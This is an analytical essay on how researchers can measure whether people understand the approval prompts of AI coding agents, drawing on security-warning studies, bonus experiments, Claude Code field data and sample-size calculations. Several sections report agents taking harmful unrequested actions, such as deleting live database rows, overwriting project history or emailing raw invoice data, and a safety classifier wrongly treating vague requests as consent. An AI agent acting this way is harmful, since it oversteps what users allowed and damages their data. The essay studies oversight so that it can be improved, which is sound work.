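If sending the auditor the right file is worth $10 to an accountant, and leaking the invoice rows would cost $990, the accountant should refuse whenever the chance of a leak is above 1%. In a disposable environment, the loss from a leak is close to zero, so the limit rises to almost 100%. A participant who weighs the outcomes this way will approve nearly every action, however well they understand what it does.

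The absence of real consequences should therefore shift response bias (c) towards approval. It may also lower sensitivity (d′), because participants with nothing to lose have less reason to read the prompt.

### Bank customers and borrowed identities

In the classic test of this problem, *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University and had them log in several times to look up details such as the date of the last statement. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with a test account, and 20 of them also read that the doctor wanted to keep his password safe.

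During the last three logins, participants saw increasingly obvious signs that the site might be a forgery. First, the browser's indicators of a secure connection disappeared. Then a maintenance notice replaced the personal picture the bank shows customers to prove the site is genuine. Finally, a full-page warning recommended closing the site. The researchers recorded who entered a password anyway.

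| Sign of a forged site | Entered password, playing a role | Entered password, own account |
|---|---|---|
| No secure connection | 36 of 36 | 27 of 27 |
| Picture missing | 35 of 35 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 22 of 35 (63%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Using real accounts made a large difference only at the full-page warning. Having something to lose doesn't help people who fail to notice that a picture is missing or don't know what its absence means.

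The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. Own-account customers ignored significantly fewer signs than all the role-players combined (p = 0.037, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time). They did not ignore significantly fewer than the role-players who hadn't read about password safety (p = 0.184). Oddly, the role-players who had read about it did worst, with 71% entering the password despite the warning. A rough 95% interval for the 27-point difference at the full-page warning runs from 1 to 52 points.

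Some flaws in the data probably made the effect of real stakes look smaller. A few role-players logged in to their own accounts by mistake, and the researchers still counted them as role-players. The researchers also excluded three own-account customers who said they had entered their passwords at the warning page, because the software recorded no password. If the software's record was correct, the own-account figure falls from 36% to 32%.

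Patrick (2007) argued in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* that the study overestimated how often real customers ignore such signs. Three people had refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, and five more had said they couldn't remember their login details, which may have been an excuse. The study may therefore have missed the most cautious customers. A colleague of one of the researchers replied that people forget passwords all the time, which leaves only three clear cases among 88 recruits.

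Patrick also thought that the classroom, the formal task sheets and the researchers' refusal to answer questions pushed students to finish the tasks regardless of what the screen showed. These pressures applied to everyone, so they cast more doubt on whether the 36% applies to everyday banking than on the difference between the groups. Another complaint was that nobody checked whether the customers using their own accounts felt at risk. If they trusted the university to protect them, the study compared no stakes with weak stakes, and the effect of full stakes could be larger.

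### Do participants blame the setting?

In 2011, Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov repeated an earlier laboratory experiment on the warnings that browsers show when a website can't prove its identity. They let participants use their preferred browser and recruited a more varied group than the original study had. Participants acted very differently in the laboratory from how they said they would act in everyday life, and they attributed the difference to the laboratory and the safety it offered.

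This is direct evidence that some people are less careful in a laboratory, but it doesn't show how many. Someone who clicked through without reading could also use "I knew it was safe here" as an excuse. People can also describe what they would do at home too favorably, as the survey about software updates found.

Participants in another study seldom mentioned the setting. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Lassak and colleagues, 2024), people created an account for what looked like a psychology study about mentally rotating objects. A week later, 119 of them received an unexpected email at their personal address about a login to the account that they hadn't made. The right response was to change the password, and 26 (22%) did.

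Seven of the 93 who didn't change it said that the account had little value or wasn't a real-world one. Fifteen said they hadn't thought much about the email, 14 said it looked suspicious, and eight hadn't understood it. Even if all seven would have protected an account they cared about, the share who acted would have risen only from 22% to 28%.

The setting probably affected more than seven people. Someone who "didn't think much of it" might have thought harder about an email from their bank, and Markert and colleagues expect that more people would react if they valued the account. But the study does show that an unimportant account is only one of many reasons for doing nothing.

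### A bonus that participants can lose

Researchers can't let an agent destroy participants' real work, but they can put money at risk. In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues tested this with 1,236 online workers, who saw a series of pop-ups asking whether to display a message. The researchers told them to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown".

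Some workers earned 2.5 cents for each correct acceptance, others earned 10 cents, and a comparison group had no bonus. Bonuses were capped at 50 cents, and accepting an "Unknown" message reset a worker's earnings to zero. The rate of wrong acceptances was 12 percentage points lower with the smaller bonus than with none (95% interval 7 to 18), and 14 points lower with the larger one (9 to 20). Afterwards, everyone was eligible for the full 50 cents, regardless of what they had clicked.

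The amount of money at risk varied between pop-ups. By the formula above, a worker with 2.5 cents saved and another 2.5 to gain should accept a message unless the chance that it is bad exceeds 50%. With 47.5 cents saved, the limit falls to 5%. A worker who has reached 50 cents can't earn any more, so they should refuse anything doubtful. An agent study could avoid this variation by giving participants the whole bonus at the start and deducting a fixed amount for each harmful action they approve.

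Wrong refusals should reduce the bonus too, or refusing everything becomes the safest way to keep it. Busse and colleagues excluded from their analysis 60 people who refused every message. Judging pop-ups was also the workers' main task, so the result doesn't show how much a bonus would help someone who is busy reconciling invoices.

Paying participants more doesn't necessarily raise the stakes. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, Lee and Bauer had 482 people use a simulated bank over several days, with "deposits" that were their pay for the study. When their personal security image disappeared, 73% entered their password anyway, and the level of pay made no difference. But participants had to log in to report the last deposit and finish the study, so higher pay may have given them more reason both to protect the account and to finish.

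The effect of stakes is also easy to confuse with the effect of instructions. Lee and Bauer describe an experiment by Herzberg and Margulies in which students could earn up to five bonus points in a real university course by spotting fake login pages, and in a later semester could lose points for mistakes. About 60% detected the fakes when a security picture was the only protection. But the students were in computer science courses and knew attacks were coming, and the researchers had excluded the 26% who didn't try to detect them. Any of these factors could explain why they did better than the bank customers.

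### Can small payments stand in for real losses?

Researchers can also create stakes by asking participants to use their own devices to run a program that only looks risky. In *It's All About The Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) offered to pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to download an unknown program and run it for an hour. The program was harmless, but workers had no way of knowing this. It ran a timer and sent the researchers some information about the computer, such as which other programs were running.

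The researchers raised the payment each week. At one cent, 22% of the people who viewed the task ran the program, and at one dollar 43% did. Half of the downloaded copies requested administrator access, which made newer versions of Windows show a prompt much like an agent's. The prompt had no detectable effect on whether people ran the program.

About 70% of the people who answered a survey afterwards knew that running unknown programs was dangerous, so lack of understanding can't explain most of these decisions. The higher payments also attracted people who rated the danger higher. Neither owning the computer nor knowing the risk made participants cautious. Many may have felt safe because a consent form said the task was research, although nothing else connected the program to a university.

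A person who sees a 1% chance of $100 in damage expects to lose one dollar on average, so a one-dollar payment roughly covers the risk. Accepting that payment doesn't mean the person values their computer at a dollar. A small bonus can therefore stand in for a small chance of a large loss, which is what a user faces when a prompt looks only slightly odd.

A small bonus can't substitute for an almost certain loss. If a prompt plainly states that the agent will delete a company's database, a user at work who approves it faces the loss of the whole database and probably the blame. A study participant who could lose 50 cents faces nothing comparable. Busse and colleagues say researchers still don't know how large a bonus would have to be to match a real security risk.

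### Files and work that participants care about

The threatened loss can also be something other than money. In a two-session version of the invoice study, participants could reconcile the accounts in the first session, then use the finished file in the second, where they would need it to earn their pay. If the agent then proposed deleting the folder, it would threaten an hour of their own work. The researcher would keep a copy, so nobody would lose anything.

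This wouldn't work for the raw-rows email, because leaking an invented supplier's invoices harms nobody. For disclosure, the file should contain something participants would rather keep private, such as a budget they wrote at the start of the session. The agent could ask their permission to send it to another participant, and the software would block the transfer even if they agreed.

If participants have to play a role, a familiar one may help. Kaiser and colleagues asked students to act as academic researchers because they expected students to find that role comfortable. For the same reason, accountants would be better participants in the invoice study than people who have never reconciled an invoice. A familiar role may make the task more absorbing, but participants still lose nothing if they make a mistake.

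All of these designs make people believe they are at risk, which raises ethical questions. Schechter and colleagues made it a strict rule to deceive participants only in ways that made them feel less safe than they were. For example, the bank connection appeared insecure, but the researchers' software kept it encrypted throughout. An agent study should follow the same rule and never tell participants that an action is harmless when it could damage their files.

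### How much of Anthropic's gap could missing stakes explain?

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers refused 13.6%. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. By that standard, a command that deletes everything is dangerous wherever it would run. But a tester could reasonably think that the same command did no harm on a machine that existed only for the study, and the comparison would then count this correct judgement as a failure to spot danger.

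The lack of real consequences could explain the whole gap only if about 794 of the 910 testers who approved the command (87%) would have refused it on their own computers. No study has measured the real number, but the other experiments allow rough guesses.

| Assumption about the testers who approved | Catch rate with real stakes |
|---|---|
| As many would change their minds as blamed the setting in the login study (7 of 93) | 20% |
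| Real stakes would have the effect of the larger bonus (14 points) | 28% |
| Real stakes would have the effect they had at the bank's full-page warning (42% fewer approvals) | 50% |

If these guesses are right, missing stakes would explain between a tenth and a half of the gap. The last row is especially uncertain, because with the rough interval for the bank study, its figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%, and the upper end would close nearly all of the gap. That row also assumes that the testers noticed the command as easily as the bank customers noticed a full-page warning. If the command was as easy to overlook as the missing picture, real stakes would raise the catch rate only to about 20%.

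The testers may also have had something at stake, because they knew someone was evaluating their paid work. A command that wiped the machine could have destroyed the code they were writing, although they may have assumed the vendor would restore it.

The lack of real stakes alone can't easily explain why the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, because the environment was equally disposable throughout.

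The bonus experiment partly supports this reply. The rate of wrong acceptances was 16 points higher (95% interval 9 to 23) when workers saw 20 routine pop-ups, rather than one, before the first one they should have refused. The best-fitting statistical model used the same increase with and without a bonus, which suggests that people can get worse with repetition even when they have money to lose. But "Unknown" messages were also much rarer for the workers who saw 20 routine pop-ups, so rarity may have caused part of the increase.

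Still, the fall over a session does not answer most of the objection. Even the early testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, and the lack of real consequences could have contributed to that figure. It could also have affected the fall itself, because testers may have needed time to realise that nothing they approved had consequences, and people with nothing to lose may stop paying attention sooner.

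Researchers could test this directly by telling a random half of the testers that the environment was disposable and the other half that it held work they needed in order to get paid. The classifier should receive the same descriptions. If it still blocked a harmless deletion on a disposable machine, its extra blocks there would suggest caution rather than better judgement.

### Which results depend least on the stakes?

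Scores on prediction tasks should depend less on real consequences than catch rates do. A tester who approves a command because the machine is disposable can still predict that the command would delete every file, and researchers can score that prediction whatever the tester has to lose. Stakes matter mainly because they affect effort. Bored participants may guess, but researchers can encourage effort by paying for accuracy. The study of how people predict GPT-4o's choices did this with ten-cent bonuses, which didn't require participants to believe that anything could go wrong.

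Differences between interfaces should also hold up fairly well if everyone works under the same conditions. Schechter and colleagues thought role-playing might still be useful for such comparisons. Busse and colleagues tried a pop-up that made workers move the mouse across the signature before they could accept. This design removed almost all of the increase in wrong acceptances after 20 routine pop-ups, and the best-fitting model again included no adjustment for the bonus. The bonus may still have affected how well the design worked, but probably not by much.

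When the consequences are not real, the size of a difference is less reliable than its direction. In the bank study, 37% of role-players withheld their password at the full-page warning and none did when the picture was missing, a 37-point difference. Among people using their own accounts, 64% withheld it at the warning and 8% when the picture was missing, a 56-point difference. The warning stopped more people in both groups, but role-playing made its advantage look smaller. Everyone saw the missing picture first, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two signs, but it shows how low stakes can hide part of an improvement.

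If nearly everyone approves because nothing can go wrong, a clear prompt and a confusing one will have almost the same catch rate. A researcher who finds no difference between two prompts in a disposable environment should therefore compare their prediction scores, or repeat the comparison with a bonus at risk, before concluding that the prompts are equally good.

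## What can field data show about comprehension?

Records of people using an agent for their own work avoid most of the problems of a test environment, because the files are real and no researcher has chosen the actions. But these records consist mainly of clicks, and a click doesn't show what the user thought the action would do.

The best-known figures come from Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of approval prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company thinks many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

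### Three users who refuse 3% of prompts

Suppose that three users each answer 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. Each of them refuses 300.

| How the user decides | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt and recognises most of the harm | 95 of 100 | 205 of 9,900 |
| Refuses 3% at random without reading | 3 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 |
| Refuses only commands that look slow | 0 of 100 | 300 of 9,900 |

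All three have an approval rate of 97%. When harmful actions are rare, a careful reader also approves nearly every action. The rate would be better evidence of understanding if harmful actions were common. For example, if 10% of the actions were harmful, a user who refused 3% of all actions could have caught at most 30% of the harmful ones.

The figure does put an upper limit on how often people refuse harmless actions. If harm is rare, Claude Code users refused at most about 3% of harmless proposals, while the volunteers in the invoice study by Hossain and colleagues refused between 8% and 14%. People in everyday use are much more willing to approve actions than those volunteers were, regardless of how much they understand.

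The approval rate also depends on which prompts the software shows. A user who refuses one command and approves a different command nine times has an approval rate of 90%. If the same user clicks "don't ask again" at the first approval, the rate is 50%, because the other eight prompts never appear. 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses prompts, so those sessions contribute few or no approvals.

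The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% is also hard to interpret. Users may have grown less careful, or newer agents may have proposed fewer actions that users didn't want. Some users had also switched to the automatic mode by August, and those who still answered prompts may always have differed from those who switched.

Users' settings show what they have allowed an agent to do, and a prediction task could test whether they understand what they allowed. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some commands run without a prompt. The company reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% allow anything run through a program such as Python, which in practice gives the agent almost the same freedom. Someone who writes the second kind of rule may know this, or may think they have allowed only a few test scripts.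 A researcher could show these users their own rule and ask which of five actions the agent could take without approval.

### Why people reject more plans than actions

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they don't approve everything. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more carefully than single actions, because a plan contains many steps. If each step had a 3% chance of being unwanted, a user who examined plans and actions equally closely would find something to reject in 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶).

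Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes, and many rejections may have nothing to do with danger. Once a user has corrected a plan, the actions that follow should need fewer refusals. For example, an accountant who has already removed "attach the invoice data" from the plan has less reason to refuse the email the agent then proposes.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared what happened in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database.

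Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level the company tested. The announcement doesn't give the number of sessions. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance if each group had 1,000 sessions, but it plausibly could be if each had 200.

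Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the system flags each kind. In this example, only the 6.3% and the 2.4% are real:

| | Manual approval | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

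Here automatic mode looks safer among flagged sessions but does slightly worse overall. This happens whenever the system flags automatic sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. It might do so if it flags sessions just because the classifier blocked a command, even though no harm occurred. Automatic sessions also tend to run longer, which gives the system more to flag. But longer sessions get more work done, so a comparison per completed task might favour automatic mode.

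Users chose their own mode, and that choice probably affected how much damage was possible. Users who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally used manual approval on live databases, where an error is most likely to score 7 or more. People who chose automatic mode may also have had more experience with agents.

A session with manual approval can also include harmful actions that nobody approved individually. If a user had allowed all Python commands, the agent could delete records through Python without showing an approval prompt. Automatic mode ignores such broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier. Some of the gap may therefore come from users' rules, and the 6.3% can't be read as the share of approval prompts for harmful actions that people misjudged.

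Using a model as the grader could also favour automatic mode. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had allowed, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A grading model that made the same mistake would record the action as requested, and the session would not be counted in the 2.4%. Human graders who didn't know which mode each session had used could check a sample.

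Field collections of harmful actions also tend to leave out harm that nobody noticed. The earlier finding that the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions in real use was based on 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Those cases came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone or something had flagged it afterwards. If an accountant approved the invoice email and the auditor never mentioned the extra rows, the leak would probably be missing from such a collection.

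### What browsers recorded

Researchers faced the same difficulty with browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during normal browsing in May and June 2013. The warnings covered sites that spread malicious software, phishing sites, and sites whose identity the browser couldn't verify. Akhawe and Felt counted how often users continued to the site anyway.

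| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In two earlier laboratory studies of a similar Firefox identity warning, between 55% and 80% of people continued, compared with 33% in the field. In one of them, by Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Mozilla reworded the warning between the laboratory studies and the field study, so the setting may account for only part of the difference. Still, the comparison is a reason to suspect that paid testers approve dangerous commands more often than people do in their own work.

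The first two rows of the table are easier to interpret than the third. Nearly all warnings about malicious software and phishing were correct, so almost everyone who continued was taking a real risk. Identity warnings often appeared because the owner had misconfigured the website, so a person who continued might have ignored the warning, or might have understood it and correctly judged that there was no attack. Approval prompts are hard to interpret for the same reason, and an even larger share of them involve no harm.

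Akhawe and Felt looked for other signs that people were paying attention. In Chrome, 81.8% of users continued past the warning when an unrecognised authority had vouched for the site, and 57.4% continued when the site's certificate had expired. Chrome named the problem in the main text of its warning. In Firefox, which named it only in a later dialog, the type of problem made little difference to how many continued. Agent designers could check whether users refuse emails to strangers more often than emails to colleagues. If not, users may not be reading the recipient.

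People seldom looked for more information in browser warnings. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of identity warnings, and none of the Firefox users in the sample opened the technical details. Users might therefore almost never see the contents of report.csv if an approval prompt puts them behind a link.

Users who were probably more technical sometimes took more risks. Firefox users on Linux continued past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The records contained no measure of skill, so the link between skill and risk-taking is only suggestive. Still, researchers can't assume that users who approve more actions understand them less.

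### More refusals without more understanding

Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning and tested separately whether people understood it and how they responded to it. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) replaced the warning's technical language with simpler text, headed "Your connection is not private". They also added a bright blue button that led back to safety, and made people click "Advanced" to find the link to the site.

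To measure whether people understood a Chrome security warning, researchers collected 7,537 answers from website visitors, who each answered one question in exchange for free access. One question asked what might happen if you ignored the warning while checking your email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read your email, and the wrong one was that your computer might get malicious software. Separately, the researchers showed several versions of the warning to people using test releases of Chrome and recorded how many chose not to continue to the site.

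| Version | Correct about the threat | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 37.7% | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 49.2% | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout | 49.2% | 58.3% |

The survey showed the text in a neutral layout, so the last two rows share one comprehension score. The new text improved that score by 11.5 points but raised the share of users who turned back by only 1.2 points, which could be chance. The new layout raised that share by another 26 points. After Google released the redesign, the share of ordinary users who turned back rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

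After correction for guessing between two answers, people scored −25% with the old text and −2% with the new one. The new score is still no better than chance, so the rewrite seems to have removed a misconception without teaching people much. The new text did not improve answers to another question, about which data a hacker could see. Most people ticked "All of the above".

The survey respondents were not the people who saw the real warnings, and they had nothing at stake. But the finding is still a clear caution for agent designers. A prompt with a large blue "Refuse" button and a faint "Allow" link would probably stop more harmful emails, along with many harmless ones, but the accountant might know no more about report.csv than before.

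In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite wording and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to agree. The researchers suspected that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. They used response times and visits to the help page as signs of whether people were thinking about the request.

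Response times can show that someone did not read a long text. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* found that about 2,500 people spent a median of six seconds on a licence page that would take at least two minutes to read. But an approval prompt may contain only a dozen words, so someone could read it all and answer in two seconds. For the invoice email, it would be more useful to record whether the user opened the attachment before answering.

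### Asking people just after they decide

Browser researchers have also asked people for their reasons on the spot, a method called experience sampling. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder, Malkin and colleagues (2018) questioned more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings. Users' reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning varied with the situation, and the researchers found no single main cause, such as habituation, for bad decisions. They concluded that designers would have to correct many smaller misunderstandings.

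*Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach) applied the method to prompts closer to an agent's, in which a website asks to use something such as the visitor's location. The study combined records from more than 100 million Chrome installations with answers from 25,706 users, most of whom gave a rational reason for their decision.

A user's reason for approving an action can be sensible but rest on a false belief. The accountant who approved the invoice email might say, "I allowed it because the auditor needs the totals." That explanation would reveal the misunderstanding, but only to a researcher who knew what was in the file. A field study therefore needs a record of each action's effects as well as the user's explanation.

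### What practitioners say about their own decisions

There appears to be no comparable study of agent users at the moment of approval. The nearest substitute is asking users what they remember. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of their 115 survey respondents about permission requests. The other eight said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
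|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They check the named file | 31.8% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |

These answers suggest that people give more attention to requests that look more dangerous. That would help with a command that deletes a folder but not with the invoice email, which looks harmless. Checking the named file wouldn't help either if the user only reads its name.

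In the 18 interviews, participants described some of the pressures. One developer said that reading and answering every request "really is exhausting", and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. A third said that with three hours left to deliver some work, they would read nothing and just test the result. One interviewee had approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did another. The interviewee learned that their prediction had failed only because the result was visible.

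People probably remember surprising prompts like that one much better than the hundreds they approved without incident. How they describe their own habits also depends on the question. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues had no logs to check the answers against, and they think more people had become less careful than the third who admitted it. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online groups, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

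Approval prompts are only one way to supervise an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned with the agent, and reviewed its work at the end. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. A developer who relies on tests may click through prompts deliberately. This works for code that can be restored, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

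### A question after a real prompt

Akhawe and Felt suggested installing a browser extension that shows a short survey after real warnings. An agent's software could do the same after a small random sample of approval prompts. After the user clicks "Allow" or refuses, but before anything runs, the software would show one question, such as "What will the recipient get?" It would then compare the answer with a record of what the action did. If the user refused, the software would have to run the action in an isolated copy of the system to get that record.

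The software should record the first click as the user's decision for the study, but let the user change their mind before the action runs. If answering the question makes many users want to reverse an approval, they probably hadn't thought about the action when they clicked.

Questions about randomly chosen actions would mostly measure how well people understand harmless ones. If 1,000 users each answered five questions and 1% of the actions were harmful, only about 50 of the 5,000 answers would concern harmful actions. Researchers could ask more often about risky types, such as emails with attachments, and then give those answers less weight when estimating the overall score.

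Few users may answer survey questions in a field study. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, but only about 100 answered the follow-up survey about their reasons. An agent study would record every participant's clicks, so researchers could at least check whether those who answered the questions approve actions as often as those who didn't. They should also give a random group of users no questions, to check whether the questions change how people respond to later approval prompts.

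### Randomising the words on the prompt

A company can show different prompts to different users, as Google did with its warnings. Each user should see the same version throughout, since someone who has seen the clearer prompt may apply what they learned to the other one. The experiment should run for months, because a new design can attract attention simply by being new.

To test the wording of a request, researchers have to keep the buttons the same. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised cookie banners in a field experiment and found that putting an option behind extra clicks strongly affected what people chose. If researchers changed the description of an email and also made the "Allow" button harder to find, they could not tell which change had affected users' choices.

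Researchers should pair the experiment with questions about what users expect, since refusals alone don't show understanding. They also need a rule for stopping the experiment early, because users' files are at risk. Felt and colleagues watched their Chrome experiment closely and would have halted it if any version had made people less cautious.

### Planted prompts in live use

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many people click the link. An agent could run the same kind of test with harmless planted prompts. Anthropic did this in an experiment with paid testers, but a field test would involve users working with their own files and deadlines.

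Planted prompts and ordinary usage data could together provide the two rates needed to calculate sensitivity (d′). The catch rate is the share of planted actions that users refuse, and the refusal rate on real prompts approximates the false refusal rate as long as real harm is rare. For example, if users refused 30% of planted actions and 3% of real ones, d′ would be about 1.4.

The catch rate would depend on how easy the planted actions were to recognise, just as a company can improve its phishing-test results by sending less convincing emails. Automatic tools can also distort the count. Security software sometimes opens the links in a test email before any employee sees them, and a user's standing rules could approve a planted action without the user seeing it. The study should count only prompts that a person answered.

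Workplace tests have also shown that this kind of deception can easily go wrong. In 2020, the web company GoDaddy apologised after sending its staff a phishing test that promised a holiday bonus. Employees may fear that a manager will use their mistakes against them, so researchers should keep individual results from employers. Users should also agree beforehand to receive occasional test prompts, even though this may make them more alert. Researchers could roughly estimate this effect by comparing users' refusals of real prompts before and after they agree.

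Users may also start to mistake real threats for tests, which is a more dangerous side effect. Suppose one real prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the software adds two planted ones. Two out of three alarming prompts would then be fake, and a busy user might reasonably assume the real one is also a test and approve it to get on with the job. To discourage this, the software should treat every approval of a planted action as a mistake, tell the user immediately, and let anyone who refuses the action continue without delay.

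Independent researchers would struggle to run any of these studies on a commercial agent, because the company controls the prompts and the records. Even interviews can be hard to arrange. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to take part, and 12 of their 17 participants came from the researchers' own company. With an open-source agent, outsiders could change the prompts themselves, but they would still have to persuade people to use it for real work.

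## How many people and how many different actions does a study need?

Researchers without access to a company's records have to recruit their own participants and write their own harmful actions. The participants are a sample of everyone who might use the agent, and the planted actions are a sample of everything harmful it might propose.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for testing many people on a few words and drawing conclusions about language in general. Their statistics allowed for chance differences between people but not between words. Clark called this treating the words as a "fixed effect", which is appropriate only if the conclusions are limited to the words tested. Researchers would make the same mistake in an approval study if they tested 500 people on only the invoice email and concluded that people miss harmful emails in general.

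How often people catch a problem varies a lot between actions. In the scalex.dev game, players missed one familiar-looking script about five times as often as obviously destructive commands. In the silent-defect study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of defects, depending on the task. The researchers had seen no such spread in their pilot, and they warn that their overall results are specific to the defects they chose.

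The choice of actions can add more uncertainty than the choice of people. When Yan's participants decided on every action, they approved 40% of the overreach. If the 238 decisions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 34% to 47%. But those decisions covered only seven different actions, with approval rates from 21% to 88%. If the seven were a random sample of all possible overreach, the interval would be roughly 20% to 60%. Almost all of the extra width comes from one action, the call to the airport.

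### Allowing for both samples

A mixed-effects logistic model takes both people and actions into account. For a harmful action j shown to person i, it can be written as:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x + uᵢ + wⱼ

Here p is the probability that the person approves the action, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The variable x is 0 for the old prompt and 1 for the new one, so β₁ is the effect of the new prompt. The term uᵢ is how much more readily this person approves than a typical person, and wⱼ is how much more readily people approve this action than a typical one. The model assumes that each of these two terms, called random intercepts, follows a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates each curve's width.

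The same β₁ can correspond to very different numbers of prevented mistakes. Suppose a typical person approves a typical harmful action 32.5% of the time with the old prompt. Hossain and colleagues estimated that their consequence summary multiplied the odds of approval by 0.61, compared with the log. At that ratio, the new prompt would lower approvals to 23%. For an action that is easy to recognise (w = −2), approvals would fall only from 6% to 4%.

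Yan and Hossain et al. both fitted models with random intercepts for people and for actions. But Yan's main result, that rules blocked less overreach than separate approval did, comes from a second model that treats the seven actions as fixed. The interval from that model shows how much the result might change with other people, but not with other actions.

In a model with only random intercepts, a new prompt also changes the odds by the same factor for every action. But a prompt that names the recipient may help with a misdirected email and do nothing for report.csv. Researchers can allow for this by giving each action its own value of β₁, called a random slope. They need a fair number of actions to estimate well how much the slopes vary.

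Researchers who treat every decision as independent will be too confident in their results. One person's decisions resemble each other, so six decisions from one person carry less information than one decision from each of six people. If this similarity doubles the variance of the results, two equally good prompts will show a statistically significant difference about 17% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

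### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to confirm the difference between the log and the consequence summary, with which volunteers approved 32.5% and 24.2% of harmful actions. Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

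n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.242 and p₂ = 0.325, this gives about 460 harmful decisions per group.

The next step is to allow for several decisions per person. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If each person makes m decisions, the researcher multiplies n by the "design effect":

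1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the correlation between decisions by the same person (ρ) is 0.2 and each person judges six harmful actions, the design effect is 2, so each group needs about 920 decisions, or roughly 153 people. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per group. Under these assumptions, a study of that size would detect a true difference of 8.3 points only about 17% of the time. It could reliably detect only a much larger improvement, such as a fall in approvals of harmful actions from 32.5% to 12%.

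The value of 0.2 for ρ is a guess, and the true figure may be lower, because the published interval for the difference is 23.5 points wide, only slightly wider than the 22.7 points expected if decisions were independent. If ρ were 0.05, about 96 people per group would be enough. A pilot study can estimate ρ, though a small one will give only a rough estimate.

Asking each person for more decisions helps less and less. With ρ at 0.2, the requirements are:

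| Harmful decisions per person | People per group | Harmful decisions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 460 |
| 6 | 153 | 920 |
| 12 | 123 | 1,470 |
| 50 | 99 | 4,970 |

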